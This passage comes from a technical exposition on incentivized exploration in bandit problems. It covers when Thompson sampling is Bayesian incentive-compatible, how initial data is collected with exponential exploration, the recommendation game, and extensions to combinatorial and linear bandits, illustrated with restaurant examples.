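If the principal knew ℓ* and always recommended the best option, every agent would follow, because a recommendation of option i would mean that i is the best. Thompson sampling comes close to this once there is enough data. *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) gives a particularly clean version of the argument.

The principal draws ℓ′ from the posterior distribution of ℓ*, so ℓ′ and ℓ* have the same distribution given the data. The principal recommends the option that is best under ℓ′, which therefore has the same distribution as the truly best option. In the example, an agent hears "restaurant 2" with probability 0.4 in every round of Thompson sampling, however much data there is.

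Now consider the expected advantage of option i over option j for an agent who is told "i". We can write ℓ* as ℓ′ minus the sampling error ℓ′ − ℓ*. The average of ℓ′ᵢ − ℓ′ⱼ when i is best under ℓ′ equals the average of ℓ*ᵢ − ℓ*ⱼ when i is truly the best. So

E[ ℓ*ᵢ − ℓ*ⱼ | told "i" ] = E[ ℓ*ᵢ − ℓ*ⱼ | i is the best ] − error

where the error is the average of (ℓ′ᵢ − ℓ*ᵢ) − (ℓ′ⱼ − ℓ*ⱼ) over the cases in which the agent is told "i". The first term is what she would gain from being told the truth, and it does not depend on the data. The recommendation is BIC if the error is no larger than this gain.

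The table shows exact values for the example with two restaurants, where the agent is told "restaurant 2".

| Meals observed at each restaurant | Gain from being told the truth | Error | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.054 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

With no data, the recommendation is random, and the agent refuses to go to restaurant 2 because it is worse by 0.1 on average. After one meal at each restaurant she is indifferent, and after two at each she strictly prefers to follow the recommendation. The formula for N gives a sufficient amount of data, but here it is far more than the principal needs unless C is very small.

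For the general proof, Sellke and Slivkins need a lower bound on the gain and an upper bound on the error. The lower bound uses the FKG inequality, by which two increasing functions of independent random variables are never negatively correlated. A higher ℓ*ᵢ increases both the lead of i over j and the chance that i is the best option, while higher values for the other options increase neither. Learning that i is the best therefore cannot reduce its expected lead, so the gain is at least g.

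### Bounding the error

The upper bound relies on a Bayesian version of a standard concentration inequality. Suppose that, whatever the truth is, some estimate computed from the data is within distance r of it with probability at least 1 − p. Then a draw from the posterior is within 2r of the truth with probability at least 1 − 2p, on average over the prior.

The draw and the data have the same joint distribution as the truth and the data. The truth is within r of the estimate except with probability p, so the same holds for the draw. Both are therefore within r of the estimate, and so within 2r of each other, with probability at least 1 − 2p.

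For instance, after 400 meals the average at a restaurant is within 0.1 of the true rate, except with probability 0.0007. A posterior draw is then within 0.2 of the true rate, except with probability 0.0014. The principal never has to compute the average, because it is enough that a good estimate exists.

The lemma implies that typical errors shrink like 1/√N. But the agent cares about the average error when she is told "i", which may happen mostly when the draw for option i is too high. The rarer the recommendation, the worse this selection effect can be. If errors follow a bell curve, their average is about 2.7 standard deviations over the worst 1% of cases, about 4 over the worst 0.01%, and about 5 over the worst millionth. Over the worst fraction δ, the average grows like √(log(1/δ)) as δ shrinks. The average error is therefore at most of order √(log(1/δ)/N), and requiring this to be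 less than g gives the formula for N.

### Why equal prior means need no warm start

Sellke and Slivkins also proved that if all options have the same prior mean, Thompson sampling is BIC from the first round. In round 1 it has no data, so the agent learns nothing from its recommendation and is willing to follow it because all options look equally good. The later rounds follow from a more general result. If the options are independent and Thompson sampling would be BIC in one round, it would also be BIC in the next, whichever option the principal tries in between.

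Data makes agents more willing to follow a recommendation because each reward moves an option's expected rate and its probability of being recommended in the same direction. In the first example, a good meal at restaurant 2 raises its expected rate from 0.5 to 0.6 and its probability of being recommended from 0.29 to 0.40. A bad meal lowers them to 0.4 and 0.17. Each quantity stays the same on average, but their average product rises from 0.143 to 0.155 because the high values occur together. The option is therefore recommended more often when it looks better, so a recommendation is stronger evidence that it is good.

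So in the other example, where restaurant 2 starts with an expected rate of 0.4, one meal at each restaurant is enough for agents to follow Thompson sampling in all later rounds. The result depends on independence. Sellke gives a counterexample with linear rewards in which Thompson sampling is BIC in round 1 but not in round 2.

### Why the switch must come at a fixed time

If the principal switches to Thompson sampling as soon as it has enough data, the timing of the switch could reveal something about the options. Sellke and Slivkins describe an initial algorithm that usually spends a long time on option 2 if option 2 is good, and then never recommends it during a certain interval, say rounds 500 to 600. With an early switch, Thompson sampling is probably running in round 550 only if option 2 turned out to be bad. An agent who hears "option 2" in that round knows that the recommendation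 comes from Thompson sampling, so she concludes that option 2 is probably bad and may refuse.

The theorem avoids this by fixing T₀ in advance and requiring that the data are certain to be complete by then. *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule, credited to Mansour and colleagues, that running one BIC algorithm after another is BIC if the switch time does not depend on the data.

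### Why the price of incentives is additive

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the first phase loses at most one unit per agent. Hence

Bayesian regret ≤ T₀ + Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling

The first term does not depend on T. The second is of order √(KT) for any prior, which is the best possible in the worst case. The earlier conversion instead multiplies regret by √L.

Ignoring constants, regret with ten options and a million agents is about 3,200 without incentives. The conversion with phases of 100 agents raises it to 32,000, plus the regret from its own initial observations. If the initial phase takes 10,000 rounds, Thompson sampling has a regret of at most 13,200. With 100 million agents, the three figures are 32,000, 320,000 and 42,000. Incentives therefore add at most the length of the initial phase to the regret of Thompson sampling. The theorem doesn't specify this length,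 because any BIC algorithm may collect the initial data.

### Correlated priors and richer messages

The FKG inequality is no longer available when options are correlated. Hu and colleagues instead assumed independence between the components that make up the options. For example, an option might be a route made up of road segments, where the principal sees the reward of each segment. The segments are independent, but routes that share segments are correlated. The number of observations needed per segment grows only polynomially with the number of segments, although there can be exponentially many routes. They also proved a version of the result for two options with any correlation.

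Kalvit and colleagues removed the independence assumption for any finite number of options. They define the gain directly as the smallest value of E[ ℓ*ᵢ − ℓ*ⱼ | i is the best ], so they do not need the FKG inequality to bound it. If this gain, g₀, and δ are both positive, it is enough to have

N₀ = C × log(2/δ) / g₀²

observations of each option. Agents then strictly prefer to follow, by a margin of at least g₀/2, so the result does not depend on how they break ties.

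The theorem applies even when a principal limited to BIC recommendations could never have collected the data. One such case is the restaurant chain whose second branch differs from the first by an amount unrelated to the first one's quality. Suppose the second branch is better by 0.1 with probability 1/4 and worse by 0.2 otherwise. If the principal pays for enough visits to both, Thompson sampling is BIC from then on. An agent told to go to the second branch would gain 0.1 if the recommendation were always right, and the paid visits provide enough data to bring the error below that.

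Their algorithm, filtered posterior sampling, also allows more informative messages. The principal draws ℓ′ from the posterior as before and applies a fixed, publicly known rule that turns ℓ′ into a message. If the message is the best option under ℓ′, this is ordinary Thompson sampling. The message can instead be a ranking of all the options, which is useful when some restaurants are closed to some agents and the principal does not know which. Each agent then picks the highest-ranked option open to her. The proof is nearly the same, because the message has the same distribution as one computed from the true ℓ*.

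More detailed messages require more data, since each one is less likely. For example, if the message ranks K options whose mean rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each ranking has probability 1/K!, and about K³ log K observations of each option are enough. People may be reluctant to follow a bare recommendation, and a ranking could help with that, although the model does not include such reluctance.

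Kalvit and colleagues still assume a common prior, a principal that commits to its algorithm, and a finite set of options. Every message must have a positive probability under the prior. The theorem assumes the principal already has the initial data, collected within a fixed number of rounds. In their general model, which has linear rewards, the data must also cover every direction. Their bound doesn't depend on T unless earlier rewards influenced which actions the principal tried in the initial phase, in which case it is larger by a factor of about d × log T. But the guarantee depends only on the initial data, so it holds even if some later agents ignore their recommendations.

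UCB (upper confidence bound), another standard algorithm, also becomes BIC with enough data. It adds a bonus to each option's average reward, larger for options with less data, and picks the highest total. The amount of data that its theorem shows to be sufficient grows with a power of 1/δ, rather than with the logarithm as for Thompson sampling, and also with log T. In the example with twenty new restaurants, where δ is 1/506, log(2/δ) is about 7, while 1/δ² is about 256,000. Thompson sampling has an advantage because it recommends each option with exactly the probability that it is the best, even with little data. UCB's recommendations match those probabilities only when its estimates are accurate, and for an option that is rarely the best, even a few mistaken recommendations can outweigh the correct ones. Both theorems give sufficient amounts of data, so they do not prove that UCB needs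 more.

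## What does it cost to collect the first data when actions are unrelated?

If the principal has N observations of each option by a fixed round T₀, it can then run Thompson sampling with at most T₀ extra regret. The extra regret therefore depends on how fast a BIC algorithm can collect those observations. The hiding method of Mansour and colleagues can be extremely slow. In the example with twenty new restaurants and one that looks slightly worse, it needs about 480 million agents for each visit to the last restaurant. In the same example, Sellke and Slivkins's ExponentialExploration algorithm can collect 100 visits to every restaurant with about 41,000 agents.

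### Letting exploration pay for more exploration

The older method hides exploration of an option j among recommendations made because data on the other options make j look best. These cases never become more common, so the principal can never explore faster. But once some agents have tried j, the principal can recommend it when the data on j itself are good. This gives later agents a much better reason to follow a recommendation of j, so ExponentialExploration can explore more often.

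The algorithm takes the options in order of prior mean, starting with the highest. N agents try option 1. For each later option j, the principal divides the agents into phases of N, and everyone in a phase gets the same recommendation. There are three kinds of phase:

- **Exploration phase:** the principal recommends option j, whatever the data show.
- **Exploitation phase:** the principal recommends the option that looks best given its data.
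- **Padded phase:** the principal already has N observations of option j and recommends j if they compare well enough with the data on earlier options. Otherwise it recommends the option that looks best.

The padded phase combines exploration and exploitation, since the principal may recommend j even when another option looks slightly better. Its rule must leave agents with a safety margin v. For every earlier option i,

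E[ (ℓ*ⱼ − ℓ*ᵢ) × 1{the principal recommends j} ] ≥ v

where 1{…} equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. BIC alone would only require v to be zero.

Let p be the probability that the principal has already run an exploration phase for option j. If it has, the next phase is a padded phase. If it hasn't, the next phase is an exploration phase with probability pv/(1 − p), and an exploitation phase otherwise. The first exploration therefore happens in that phase with probability (1 − p) × pv/(1 − p) = pv, so p grows to p(1 + v).

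An agent who is recommended option j doesn't know which kind of phase she is in. Padded phases contribute at least pv to her expected gain over option i. New exploration happens with probability pv and lowers her reward by at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it reduces her expected gain by at most pv. Exploitation phases never reduce it. Her total expected gain is therefore at least zero, so she follows the recommendation. This argument requires the principal to decide when to explore using its own random draws, so that p doesn't depend on the true rewards.

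Suppose p starts at one in a million and v is 0.1, so that p grows by 10% in each phase.

| Phases completed | Probability that exploration has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 25 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 100 | 1.4% |
| 138 | 52% |
| 145 | 100% |

A principal that explored at a constant rate of one in a million would need a million phases. Starting at one in a billion would add only 73 phases to the 145, because the number of phases depends on the logarithm of the starting probability. The margin v matters much more, since getting from one in a million to certainty would take 1,389 phases with v = 0.01. Schiffer and Sellke later used similar compounding on the unit ball, where the recommended action tilts further and further towards an untried direction.

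### The game that sets the growth factor

The largest possible margin is the value of a zero-sum game between the principal and an imaginary opponent, which Sellke and Slivkins call the recommendation game. The principal sees N observations of each option up to j, then either recommends j or does nothing. The opponent picks an earlier option i without seeing the data. The principal wins ℓ*ⱼ − ℓ*ᵢ if it recommends j, and nothing otherwise. A rule has margin v exactly when it wins at least v on average against every choice of i.

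By the minimax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if the opponent has to announce her strategy first. Her strategy may be random, choosing each earlier option i with some probability qᵢ. The principal's best reply is to recommend j whenever it looks better than the average of the earlier options with these weights. With unlimited data, the value is therefore

v = minimum over q of E[ max(ℓ*ⱼ − Σᵢ qᵢ ℓ*ᵢ, 0) ]

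By this formula, having many competitors need not make exploration slow, because option j only has to beat a fixed average of them, rather than all of them at once. In the restaurant example, the last restaurant's expected rate of good meals is 0.4, and the others' rates are uniform between 0 and 1. Since the others are all alike, the opponent does best by weighting them equally. The average of twenty uniform rates is usually close to 0.5. The last restaurant beats that average with a probability of nearly one third, but beats all twenty restaurants with a probability of only 1/506. The value of the game is 0.1 with one competitor and 0.047 with twenty, and it never falls below 0.043 however many there are. An agent who hears "the last restaurant" may suspect that some other restaurant is better, but she doesn't know which one.

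With limited data the margin is smaller. Let V be the smallest value of the game over all options when data is unlimited. Sellke and Slivkins show that, up to a constant factor, log(1/V)/V² observations of each option guarantee a margin of at least V/10. In the example, 100 visits to each restaurant give a margin of about 0.045.

The general proof shows that a suitable rule exists but not how to compute it. With two options, the principal can recommend the one with the higher average reward so far. For Beta priors, Sellke and Slivkins also give a rule that can be computed efficiently for any number of options.

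### Where the first exploration comes from

The growth needs a positive starting probability, which the principal gets from the event that the first N₀ trials of every earlier option all gave zero reward. N₀ is large enough that option j looks best after these failures. The principal starts with an exploitation phase based on these trials, so the agents in that phase try option j if the event has happened.

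This is not yet enough, because whether agents try option j now depends on how good the other options are. The principal therefore adds a second phase, in which it recommends j with a small fixed probability regardless of the data. The rest of the time, it runs a padded phase if the run of failures has happened, because it then already has data on j, and exploits if not. The margin from the padded phase makes up for the exploration if the fixed probability is about v times the probability of the run of failures.

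In the restaurant example, one bad meal lowers a new restaurant's expected rate to 1/3, so N₀ = 1 is enough. All twenty first meals are bad with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. With a margin of 0.045, the starting probability is one in 23 million, and it reaches 1 after 386 phases. At 100 agents per phase, this takes about 38,800 agents, including the two starting phases. Visiting each new restaurant 100 times takes only 2,000 agents, because the new restaurants all look equally good at first and agents go wherever the principal sends them.

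### Upper and lower bounds

Let P₀ be the probability of the run of failures before the last option. If N is large enough for the padded phases and the starting phases, ExponentialExploration collects N observations of each of the K options within

C × K × (N / V) × log( 1 / (V × P₀) )

rounds, where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The number of rounds is fixed in advance, as the switch to Thompson sampling requires.

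To see how much better another BIC algorithm could be, suppose that one is certain to try every option within T rounds. Fix an option j and any weighted average of the other options, and let D be the lead of j over this average. Whenever an agent hears "option j", BIC requires the expected value of D to be non-negative. Summing over all rounds gives E[nⱼ × D] ≥ 0, where nⱼ is the number of agents who try option j. At best, nⱼ is T when D is positive and 1 when it is negative. Therefore

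T ≥ E[ max(−D, 0) ] / E[ max(D, 0) ]

The opponent minimises the denominator in the recommendation game, so a low game value makes exploration slow for every BIC algorithm. The full lower bound is the largest of K, N₀ and this ratio maximised over all choices of j and weights. The bound assumes that each reward is 0 or 1, since a reward with many decimal places could reveal an option's quality in a single trial.

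The two bounds can be far apart. In the restaurant example the ratio is only about 3, so the lower bound is 21 agents, one per restaurant. But if every prior has a variance of at least σ², the upper bound is at most a polynomial in the lower bound and 1/σ. This is true even though the lower bound covers only trying each option once, while the upper bound covers collecting enough data to start Thompson sampling. So when variances are bounded away from zero, the bounds agree on whether the number of agents needed is polynomial or exponential.

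Sellke and Slivkins show that the condition on variances is necessary. Suppose option 1 has a mean reward of 0.501 or 0.499 with equal probability, and option 2 has a mean reward of exactly 0.4999999. One failure of option 1 makes option 2 look better, and the principal can get both tried within three rounds. Thompson sampling, however, initially recommends option 2 about half the time, almost regardless of how good option 1 is, and becomes BIC only after about 25 trials of option 1. If the possible values of option 1 were ten times closer together and the gap between the two options' prior means were a hundred times smaller, Thompson sampling would need ten times as many trials. Three rounds would still be enough to try both options.

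### When many options are a problem

To separate the effect of the number of options from that of the priors, Sellke and Slivkins suppose that all priors come from a fixed, finite list and satisfy pairwise non-dominance. Let Φ be the highest prior mean on the list. There are two cases:

- If every prior on the list leaves some chance of a mean reward above Φ, the number of rounds needed to start Thompson sampling grows at most like K³.
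- If some prior rules out any mean reward above a level that is itself below Φ, then for some combinations of priors from the list even one trial of each option takes a number of rounds exponential in K.

The only gap is the borderline case in which a prior's highest possible value is exactly Φ.

The restaurant example belongs to the polynomial case because the last restaurant's rate could be anywhere up to 1. If its rate were instead uniform between 0 and 0.4, it could still be better than any given competitor, but it could beat the average of the others only if that average were below 0.4. Averages of many uniform rates are rarely that low. With this cap, the lower bound is about 3,000 agents with 20 competitors and about 10 million with 100. A cap of 0.8 would avoid this problem because 0.8 is well above the average of 0.5.

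In the polynomial case, a faster algorithm by Sellke and Slivkins takes a number of rounds proportional to K when N is fixed. It picks one option at random and uses exponential growth for that option alone. It then hides the first trials of the other options among recommendations of that option. An agent who hears "option 7" cannot tell whether the principal picked option 7 at the start and found it good, or is trying it for the first time.

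### When strong beliefs are a problem

Low-variance priors are the main reason that collecting the first data can take many agents. Suppose two options have mean rewards with normal priors centred on 0.6 and 0.4, with the same standard deviation σ, truncated to [0, 1]. The lower bound on the number of agents is about 41 for σ = 0.1, about 4,100 for σ = 0.05, and about 4.4 billion for σ = 0.025. Agents have a reason to try option 2 only because it might be better, and this becomes very unlikely as they grow more certain of the 0.2 gap.

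For K options with priors of this kind, Sellke and Slivkins bound the number of rounds by K³ times a polynomial in 1/σ and exp(R²), where R is the largest distance between two centres in standard deviations. If two centres are a fixed distance apart, the number of rounds must be at least exponential in 1/σ². A normal belief with variance σ² is about as strong as one based on 1/σ² observations, so the number of rounds grows exponentially with the amount of evidence agents already seem to have.

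Beta priors lead to the same conclusion. The strength of a Beta prior is the sum of its two parameters, so a restaurant that starts with a uniform prior has a strength equal to the number of past meals plus 2. If every prior has a strength of at most M, the number of rounds is at most K³ × min(K, M)^O(M), which is polynomial in K for fixed M. If two options have a strength of at least M and clearly different prior means, the number of rounds is exponential in M even when K = 2.

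Exploration is much easier when agents know only one option well. Suppose an old restaurant has thousands of reviews and its rate of good meals is close to 0.6, while the rate of a new one is uniform between 0 and 1. The new restaurant is better with a probability of about 0.4, and its average lead, counted as zero when it is worse, is about 0.08. More reviews of the old restaurant hardly change these numbers. They do mean that the principal needs a longer run of bad meals at the old restaurant to start exploring, but the probability of that run affects the number of rounds only through its logarithm. For two Beta priors with strengths M and m, where m is smaller, the number of rounds grows at most quadratically in M and exponentially only in m, up to logarithmic factors.

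With more options, collecting the first data takes even longer, though only slightly if the well-known option is near the top of the order. But if two options are well known and have clearly different means, the time needed is again exponential in M.

All these figures count rounds. The regret in those rounds may be lower, because many agents receive good recommendations. Sellke and Slivkins leave open whether a principal could collect the data with regret only polynomial in 1/σ.

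### Combinations of independent items

Collecting the first data also has a cost when each action is a set of independent items, as a route is a set of road segments. In this setting, the combinatorial semibandit, the d items are called atoms. The agent earns the sum of the rewards of the atoms in the chosen action, and the principal observes each of those rewards separately.

Hu and colleagues, who proved that Thompson sampling is BIC in this setting once each atom has polynomially many observations, also designed algorithms to collect those observations. The algorithms use a sequence of actions in which each one looks best if every atom in the earlier actions has so far given zero reward. As in the older method for separate options, the number of rounds is inversely proportional to the probability of such a run of zeros. This number is exponential in d if the priors are Beta distributions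 and the actions are all the sets of a given size, and the exponent grows to d² for arbitrary sets. For more general priors, they treat the problem as reinforcement learning, and the exponent grows to d³.

Sellke replaced these methods with exponential growth, so the probability of the run of failures matters mainly through its logarithm. The algorithm explores one atom at a time, so the recommendation game changes. The principal recommends an action that contains atom j, or does nothing. The opponent sees the recommendation and replies with any action that does not contain j. The principal wins the difference between the two actions' rewards.

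Let V now be the smallest value of this game over all atoms, with unlimited data on the atoms explored so far. In each phase, the probability of exploration grows by a factor of 1 + V/(2d), because an agent who explores may lose up to d, one unit for each atom. Sellke's algorithm is certain to collect N observations of each atom within a number of rounds of order

d^(3+α) × N^(1+α) / V

if N is large enough. The constant α depends on how likely each atom is to be nearly worthless. The chance that its mean reward is below x must be at least exp(−x^(−α)), and for uniform priors α = 0.37 satisfies this. Each atom's prior must also have a mean and a variance that are not too close to zero. The bound is polynomial in d whenever 1/V is, but Sellke does not show that this is always the case.

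Sellke proves a lower bound by comparing agents who follow every recommendation with agents who avoid atom j. When the principal first recommends an action with atom j, avoiding it increases the agents' reward on average. In later rounds, avoiding it reduces their reward by at most V′, the value of an easier game in which the principal knows the rewards of all the other atoms. If every atom has a variance of at least σ², exploring atom j takes at least on the order of σ²/(d × V′) rounds.

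V can be smaller than V′, so the two bounds may be far apart. With separate options, the principal can explore in order of prior mean and does not need data on later options to persuade agents to try the next one. Atoms have no such natural order. A road segment may look attractive only in combination with another that the principal has not explored yet, and data on that second segment could make agents easier to persuade.

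## What changes when rewards are linear in the action?

In a linear bandit, observing a reward from one action changes the expected reward of almost every other action. Suppose the action set contains (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the two entries of ℓ* have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and rewards have normal noise with variance 1. If an agent takes (1, 0) and earns 1, the expected value of ℓ*₁ rises from 0 to 0.5, so the expected reward of (0.8, 0.6) rises from 0 to 0.4, although nobody has tried it. Under this prior, the correlation between the mean rewards of two unit vectors is their inner product, here 0.8.

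The problem remains under any prior. The mean rewards of three actions in the plane always satisfy a fixed linear relation, so they cannot all be uncertain and independent. The same holds whenever there are more actions than dimensions.

### Why the earlier proof fails

Sellke and Slivkins used the FKG inequality to show that, when options are independent, learning that one is the best cannot reduce its average lead over another.

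Linear rewards can break this guarantee. Keep the standard normal prior and take three actions:

- A₁ = (1, 0)
- A₂ = (−1, 0)
- A₃ = (1.8, 0.6)

The lead of A₁ over A₂ is 2ℓ*₁, which averages 0.80 if negative values are counted as zero. A₁ is the best action only if ℓ*₁ is positive, so that it beats A₂, and 0.8ℓ*₁ + 0.6ℓ*₂ is negative, so that it beats A₃. In those cases its average lead over A₂ is 0.78. If A₃ were (2, 0.1) instead, this average would be 0.12, and with (2, 0.01) it would be 0.0125.

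This happens because A₃'s reward is about twice A₁'s when ℓ*₁ is large. A₁ can beat A₃ only when ℓ*₂ is negative enough to make up for that, which is most likely when ℓ*₁ is small and A₁ is therefore hardly better than A₂. If the options were independent, learning that A₁ beats a third option could only raise A₁'s expected reward.

Sellke therefore replaces independence with an assumption about the shape of the prior. The measure of data also changes, because counting the observations of each action no longer makes sense when there may be infinitely many actions and each trial gives information about many of them.

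### Measuring data by direction

When rewards are linear in the action, it is natural to measure exploration by how much the principal has learned about each direction of ℓ*. Let M be the sum of A ⊗ A over all actions A played so far, where A ⊗ A is the d × d matrix with entries AᵢAⱼ. For any unit vector u, uᵀMu is the sum of ⟨A, u⟩² over those actions, so it measures how much they have tested direction u. The actions achieve λ-spectral exploration if uᵀMu is at least λ for every unit vector u, or equivalently if every eigenvalue of M is at least λ.

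Suppose one agent has taken (1, 0) and another (0.8, 0.6). With semicolons between the rows,

M = [1, 0; 0, 0] + [0.64, 0.48; 0.48, 0.36] = [1.64, 0.48; 0.48, 0.36]

The eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the data satisfy 0.2-spectral exploration. The least-covered direction is (0.32, −0.95), which is almost perpendicular to both actions. If the noise has variance 1 and the principal chose the actions in advance, the ordinary least-squares estimate of ℓ* has variance 1/0.2 = 5 in that direction and 1/1.8 = 0.56 in the best-covered one.

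To reach 100-spectral exploration with these two actions, the principal needs 500 agents on each, or 1,000 in all. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), 200 agents would be enough. If every agent takes (1, 0), the smallest eigenvalue remains zero, even with a million agents.

In d dimensions, every unit vector adds exactly 1 to the sum of the eigenvalues. Therefore γ-spectral exploration always takes at least dγ agents.

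### The theorem

Sellke assumes that the prior is r-regular and the action set is ε-separated. A prior is r-regular if ℓ* is uniformly distributed on a convex body that contains the ball of radius r around the origin and lies inside the unit ball. An action set is ε-separated if its actions are unit vectors and any two are at least ε apart.

r measures how much uncertainty the prior leaves about the direction of ℓ*. If ℓ* is uniform on the unit ball, r is 1. If it is uniform on a cube whose corners touch the unit sphere, r is 1/√d, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions. The body need not be centred at the origin, so some actions may look better than others at the start, and the entries of ℓ* may be correlated. But r must be positive, which excludes, for example, a prior under which ℓ*₁ is certainly positive.

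Under these assumptions, Thompson sampling is BIC at time t if the data collected before t are certain to satisfy γ-spectral exploration with

γ ≥ C × d⁴ × log(t) × log(4/(rε)) / (r²ε²)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. With d = 10, r = 1 and ε = 0.5, this is about 83,000 × C × log(t), so the initial phase takes at least 830,000 × C × log(t) agents. Doubling the dimension multiplies the required γ by 16. These are sufficient amounts and may be far more than the principal needs.

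The formula does not depend on the number of actions, although an ε-separated set can contain exponentially many of them. The known regret bounds for Thompson sampling with linear rewards do not depend on it either. Schiffer and Sellke note that the Bayesian regret after the initial phase is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, and the frequentist regret is of order d^(3/2) × √T. With d = 10 and a million agents, the Bayesian bound is 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The √(KT) bound for K unrelated actions would be 100,000 when K = 10,000.

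A principal that meets the condition at some fixed time can run Thompson sampling in all later rounds. But for some action sets, a BIC algorithm needs exponentially many agents to collect the data required to meet the condition.

### How convexity replaces independence

As with unrelated options, an agent follows Thompson sampling if she loses less reward from the error in the posterior draw than she would gain from being told the truth. The proof bounds three quantities. The running example has a uniform prior on the unit disc and eight equally spaced unit vectors as actions, so r = 1 and neighbouring actions are 0.77 apart.

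**How often each action is the best.** Action A is the best for every ℓ* that points in nearly the same direction. More precisely, the ball of radius rε/4 around the point (r/2)A lies inside the convex body, and A is the best action everywhere in that ball. The whole body fits in the unit ball, so A is the best with probability at least

δ = (rε/4)^d

In the example this bound is 0.037, and the true probability is 1/8. In 20 dimensions with r = 1 and ε = 0.5, the bound is less than one in 10¹⁷, but only its logarithm matters, and log(1/δ) is about 42.

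When A is the best action, its lead over another action A′ is ⟨ℓ*, A − A′⟩, which is never negative. The region where A is best is convex, because each comparison with another action cuts the convex body along a plane, and ℓ* is uniformly distributed on that region. The region contains a ball of radius rε/4. Across this ball the lead varies by rε/2 times the distance between A and A′, so it must reach at least that value somewhere in the ball.

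In a convex region of d dimensions, the average of a linear function lies at least 1/(d + 1) of the way from its minimum to its maximum. A triangle is the extreme case in the plane, since its centre of mass is one third of the way up from its base. So when A is the best action, its average lead over A′ is at least

rε / (2(d + 1)) × (distance between A and A′)

In the example this gives 0.098 for two neighbouring actions, and the true value is 0.19. Without convexity, most of the probability could lie where A and A′ are almost tied.

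**How large the error is.** The error is the average of ⟨ℓ′ − ℓ*, A − A′⟩ over the cases in which Thompson sampling recommends A, where ℓ′ is the posterior draw. Spectral exploration makes ℓ′ close to ℓ* in every direction, so this is also proportional to the distance between A and A′. It is at most of order

√( d × log(t) × log(1/δ) / γ ) × (distance between A and A′)

The factor log(1/δ) comes from the same selection effect as with unrelated options. The factor d × log(t) arises because the principal may have chosen its actions in response to earlier rewards. For example, a principal that abandons a direction after one bad reward never learns whether the reward was bad luck, so its estimates are biased. When the initial actions are fixed in advance and the prior is uniform on the unit ball, Kalvit and colleagues obtain a bound that grows like d³.

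The distance between A and A′ appears in both the lead and the error, so it cancels. Since log(1/δ) = d × log(4/(rε)), the error is smaller than the lead if rε/d exceeds a constant times √(d² × log(t) × log(4/(rε)) / γ). Solving for γ gives the theorem. Of the four factors of d, two come from the size of the lead, one from the rarity of each recommendation, and one from the adaptive choice of actions.

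Since the proof considers one round at a time, the action set may differ from agent to agent if the principal sees which actions each agent has. Sellke also extends the theorem to generalised linear rewards, where the expected reward is a known increasing function of ⟨A, ℓ*⟩. This suits binary rewards, such as whether a customer clicks on a link, because a linear formula could give probabilities below 0 or above 1. An increasing function does not change which action is best, so the regions in the proof stay the same. But the principal needs more data if the function is nearly flat in places, because rewards there provide little information about ℓ*.

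### Actions that are close together

The formula for γ grows without limit as ε goes to zero, so it is no use for a continuous action set such as the unit ball, where each action has probability zero of being the best. The best action's advantage over a near neighbour is also tiny. On the unit sphere, if A points along ℓ*, an action at a small distance x from A is worse by about x²/2 times the length of ℓ*. The effect of an error in ℓ′ shrinks only in proportion to x, so for close enough neighbours it exceeds A's advantage.

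Suppose the action set is the unit disc, the prior is standard normal, and the principal has 100-spectral exploration in the horizontal direction but only 25 in the vertical. The posterior draw ℓ′ then has more error in its vertical entry, so an agent who knew ℓ′ would estimate ℓ* by multiplying the horizontal entry by 100/101 and the vertical entry by 25/26. If Thompson sampling recommends the direction at 45 degrees, she prefers 44.2 degrees. The recommendation is not BIC, but following it lowers her expected reward by only about 0.00013. If the only actions were the eight equally spaced ones, she would stay at 45 degrees, the closest available action to the one she prefers.

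The usual solution is to require only ε-BIC. Schiffer and Sellke use the theorem in this form for r-regular priors, where Thompson sampling is ε-BIC once the data satisfy spectral exploration of order d⁴/(r²ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

One can also recommend only actions from a finite ε-separated set that has a member within ε of every unit vector. The theorem applies to this set, so no agent wants to switch to another member. An agent might still prefer an action outside the set, but on the unit sphere switching would gain her at most ε²/2, since ℓ* has length at most 1.

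This causes regret of up to ε²/2 per agent, even after the principal has learned ℓ* perfectly. Over a million agents, the total can reach 5,000 with ε = 0.1 and 50 with ε = 0.01, but the finer set needs at least 100 times as much initial data.

### When more data makes agents less willing

When options are independent, Thompson sampling stays BIC once it is BIC, and it is BIC from the start if the prior means are equal. Sellke shows that both results fail for linear rewards, using the three actions from the FKG example: A₁ = (1, 0), A₂ = (−1, 0) and A₃ = (1.8, 0.6), with a standard normal prior. The calculation is simplest when rewards have no noise.

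All three actions have an expected reward of zero under the prior, so agent 1 follows any recommendation. Thompson sampling recommends A₁ to her with probability 0.10, A₂ with probability 0.47 and A₃ with probability 0.43.

Now suppose that agent 2 hears "A₁". She considers what agent 1 may have done.

Agent 1 takes A₁ or A₂ with probability 0.57. If so, the principal knows ℓ*₁ exactly and still knows nothing about ℓ*₂. The table shows what happens for several values of ℓ*₁.

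| ℓ*₁ | Chance that agent 2 hears "A₁" | Expected reward of A₁ | Expected reward of A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 9% | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2 | 3.6 |

Whenever the principal recommends A₁, ℓ*₁ is positive and A₃ has a higher expected reward than A₁. Thompson sampling recommends A₁ only because its random draw of ℓ*₂ was very negative. On average, ℓ*₁ is 0.39 when the principal recommends A₁ to agent 2.

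Agent 1 takes A₃ with probability 0.43, in which case the principal knows only 1.8ℓ*₁ + 0.6ℓ*₂. In Sellke's example, ℓ* averages (0.39, −1.17) when A₁ is the best action, so the average reward of A₃ is then 1.8 × 0.39 − 0.6 × 1.17 = 0. Recommending A₁ based on the reward of A₃ therefore leaves agent 2's expectation of ℓ* at zero.

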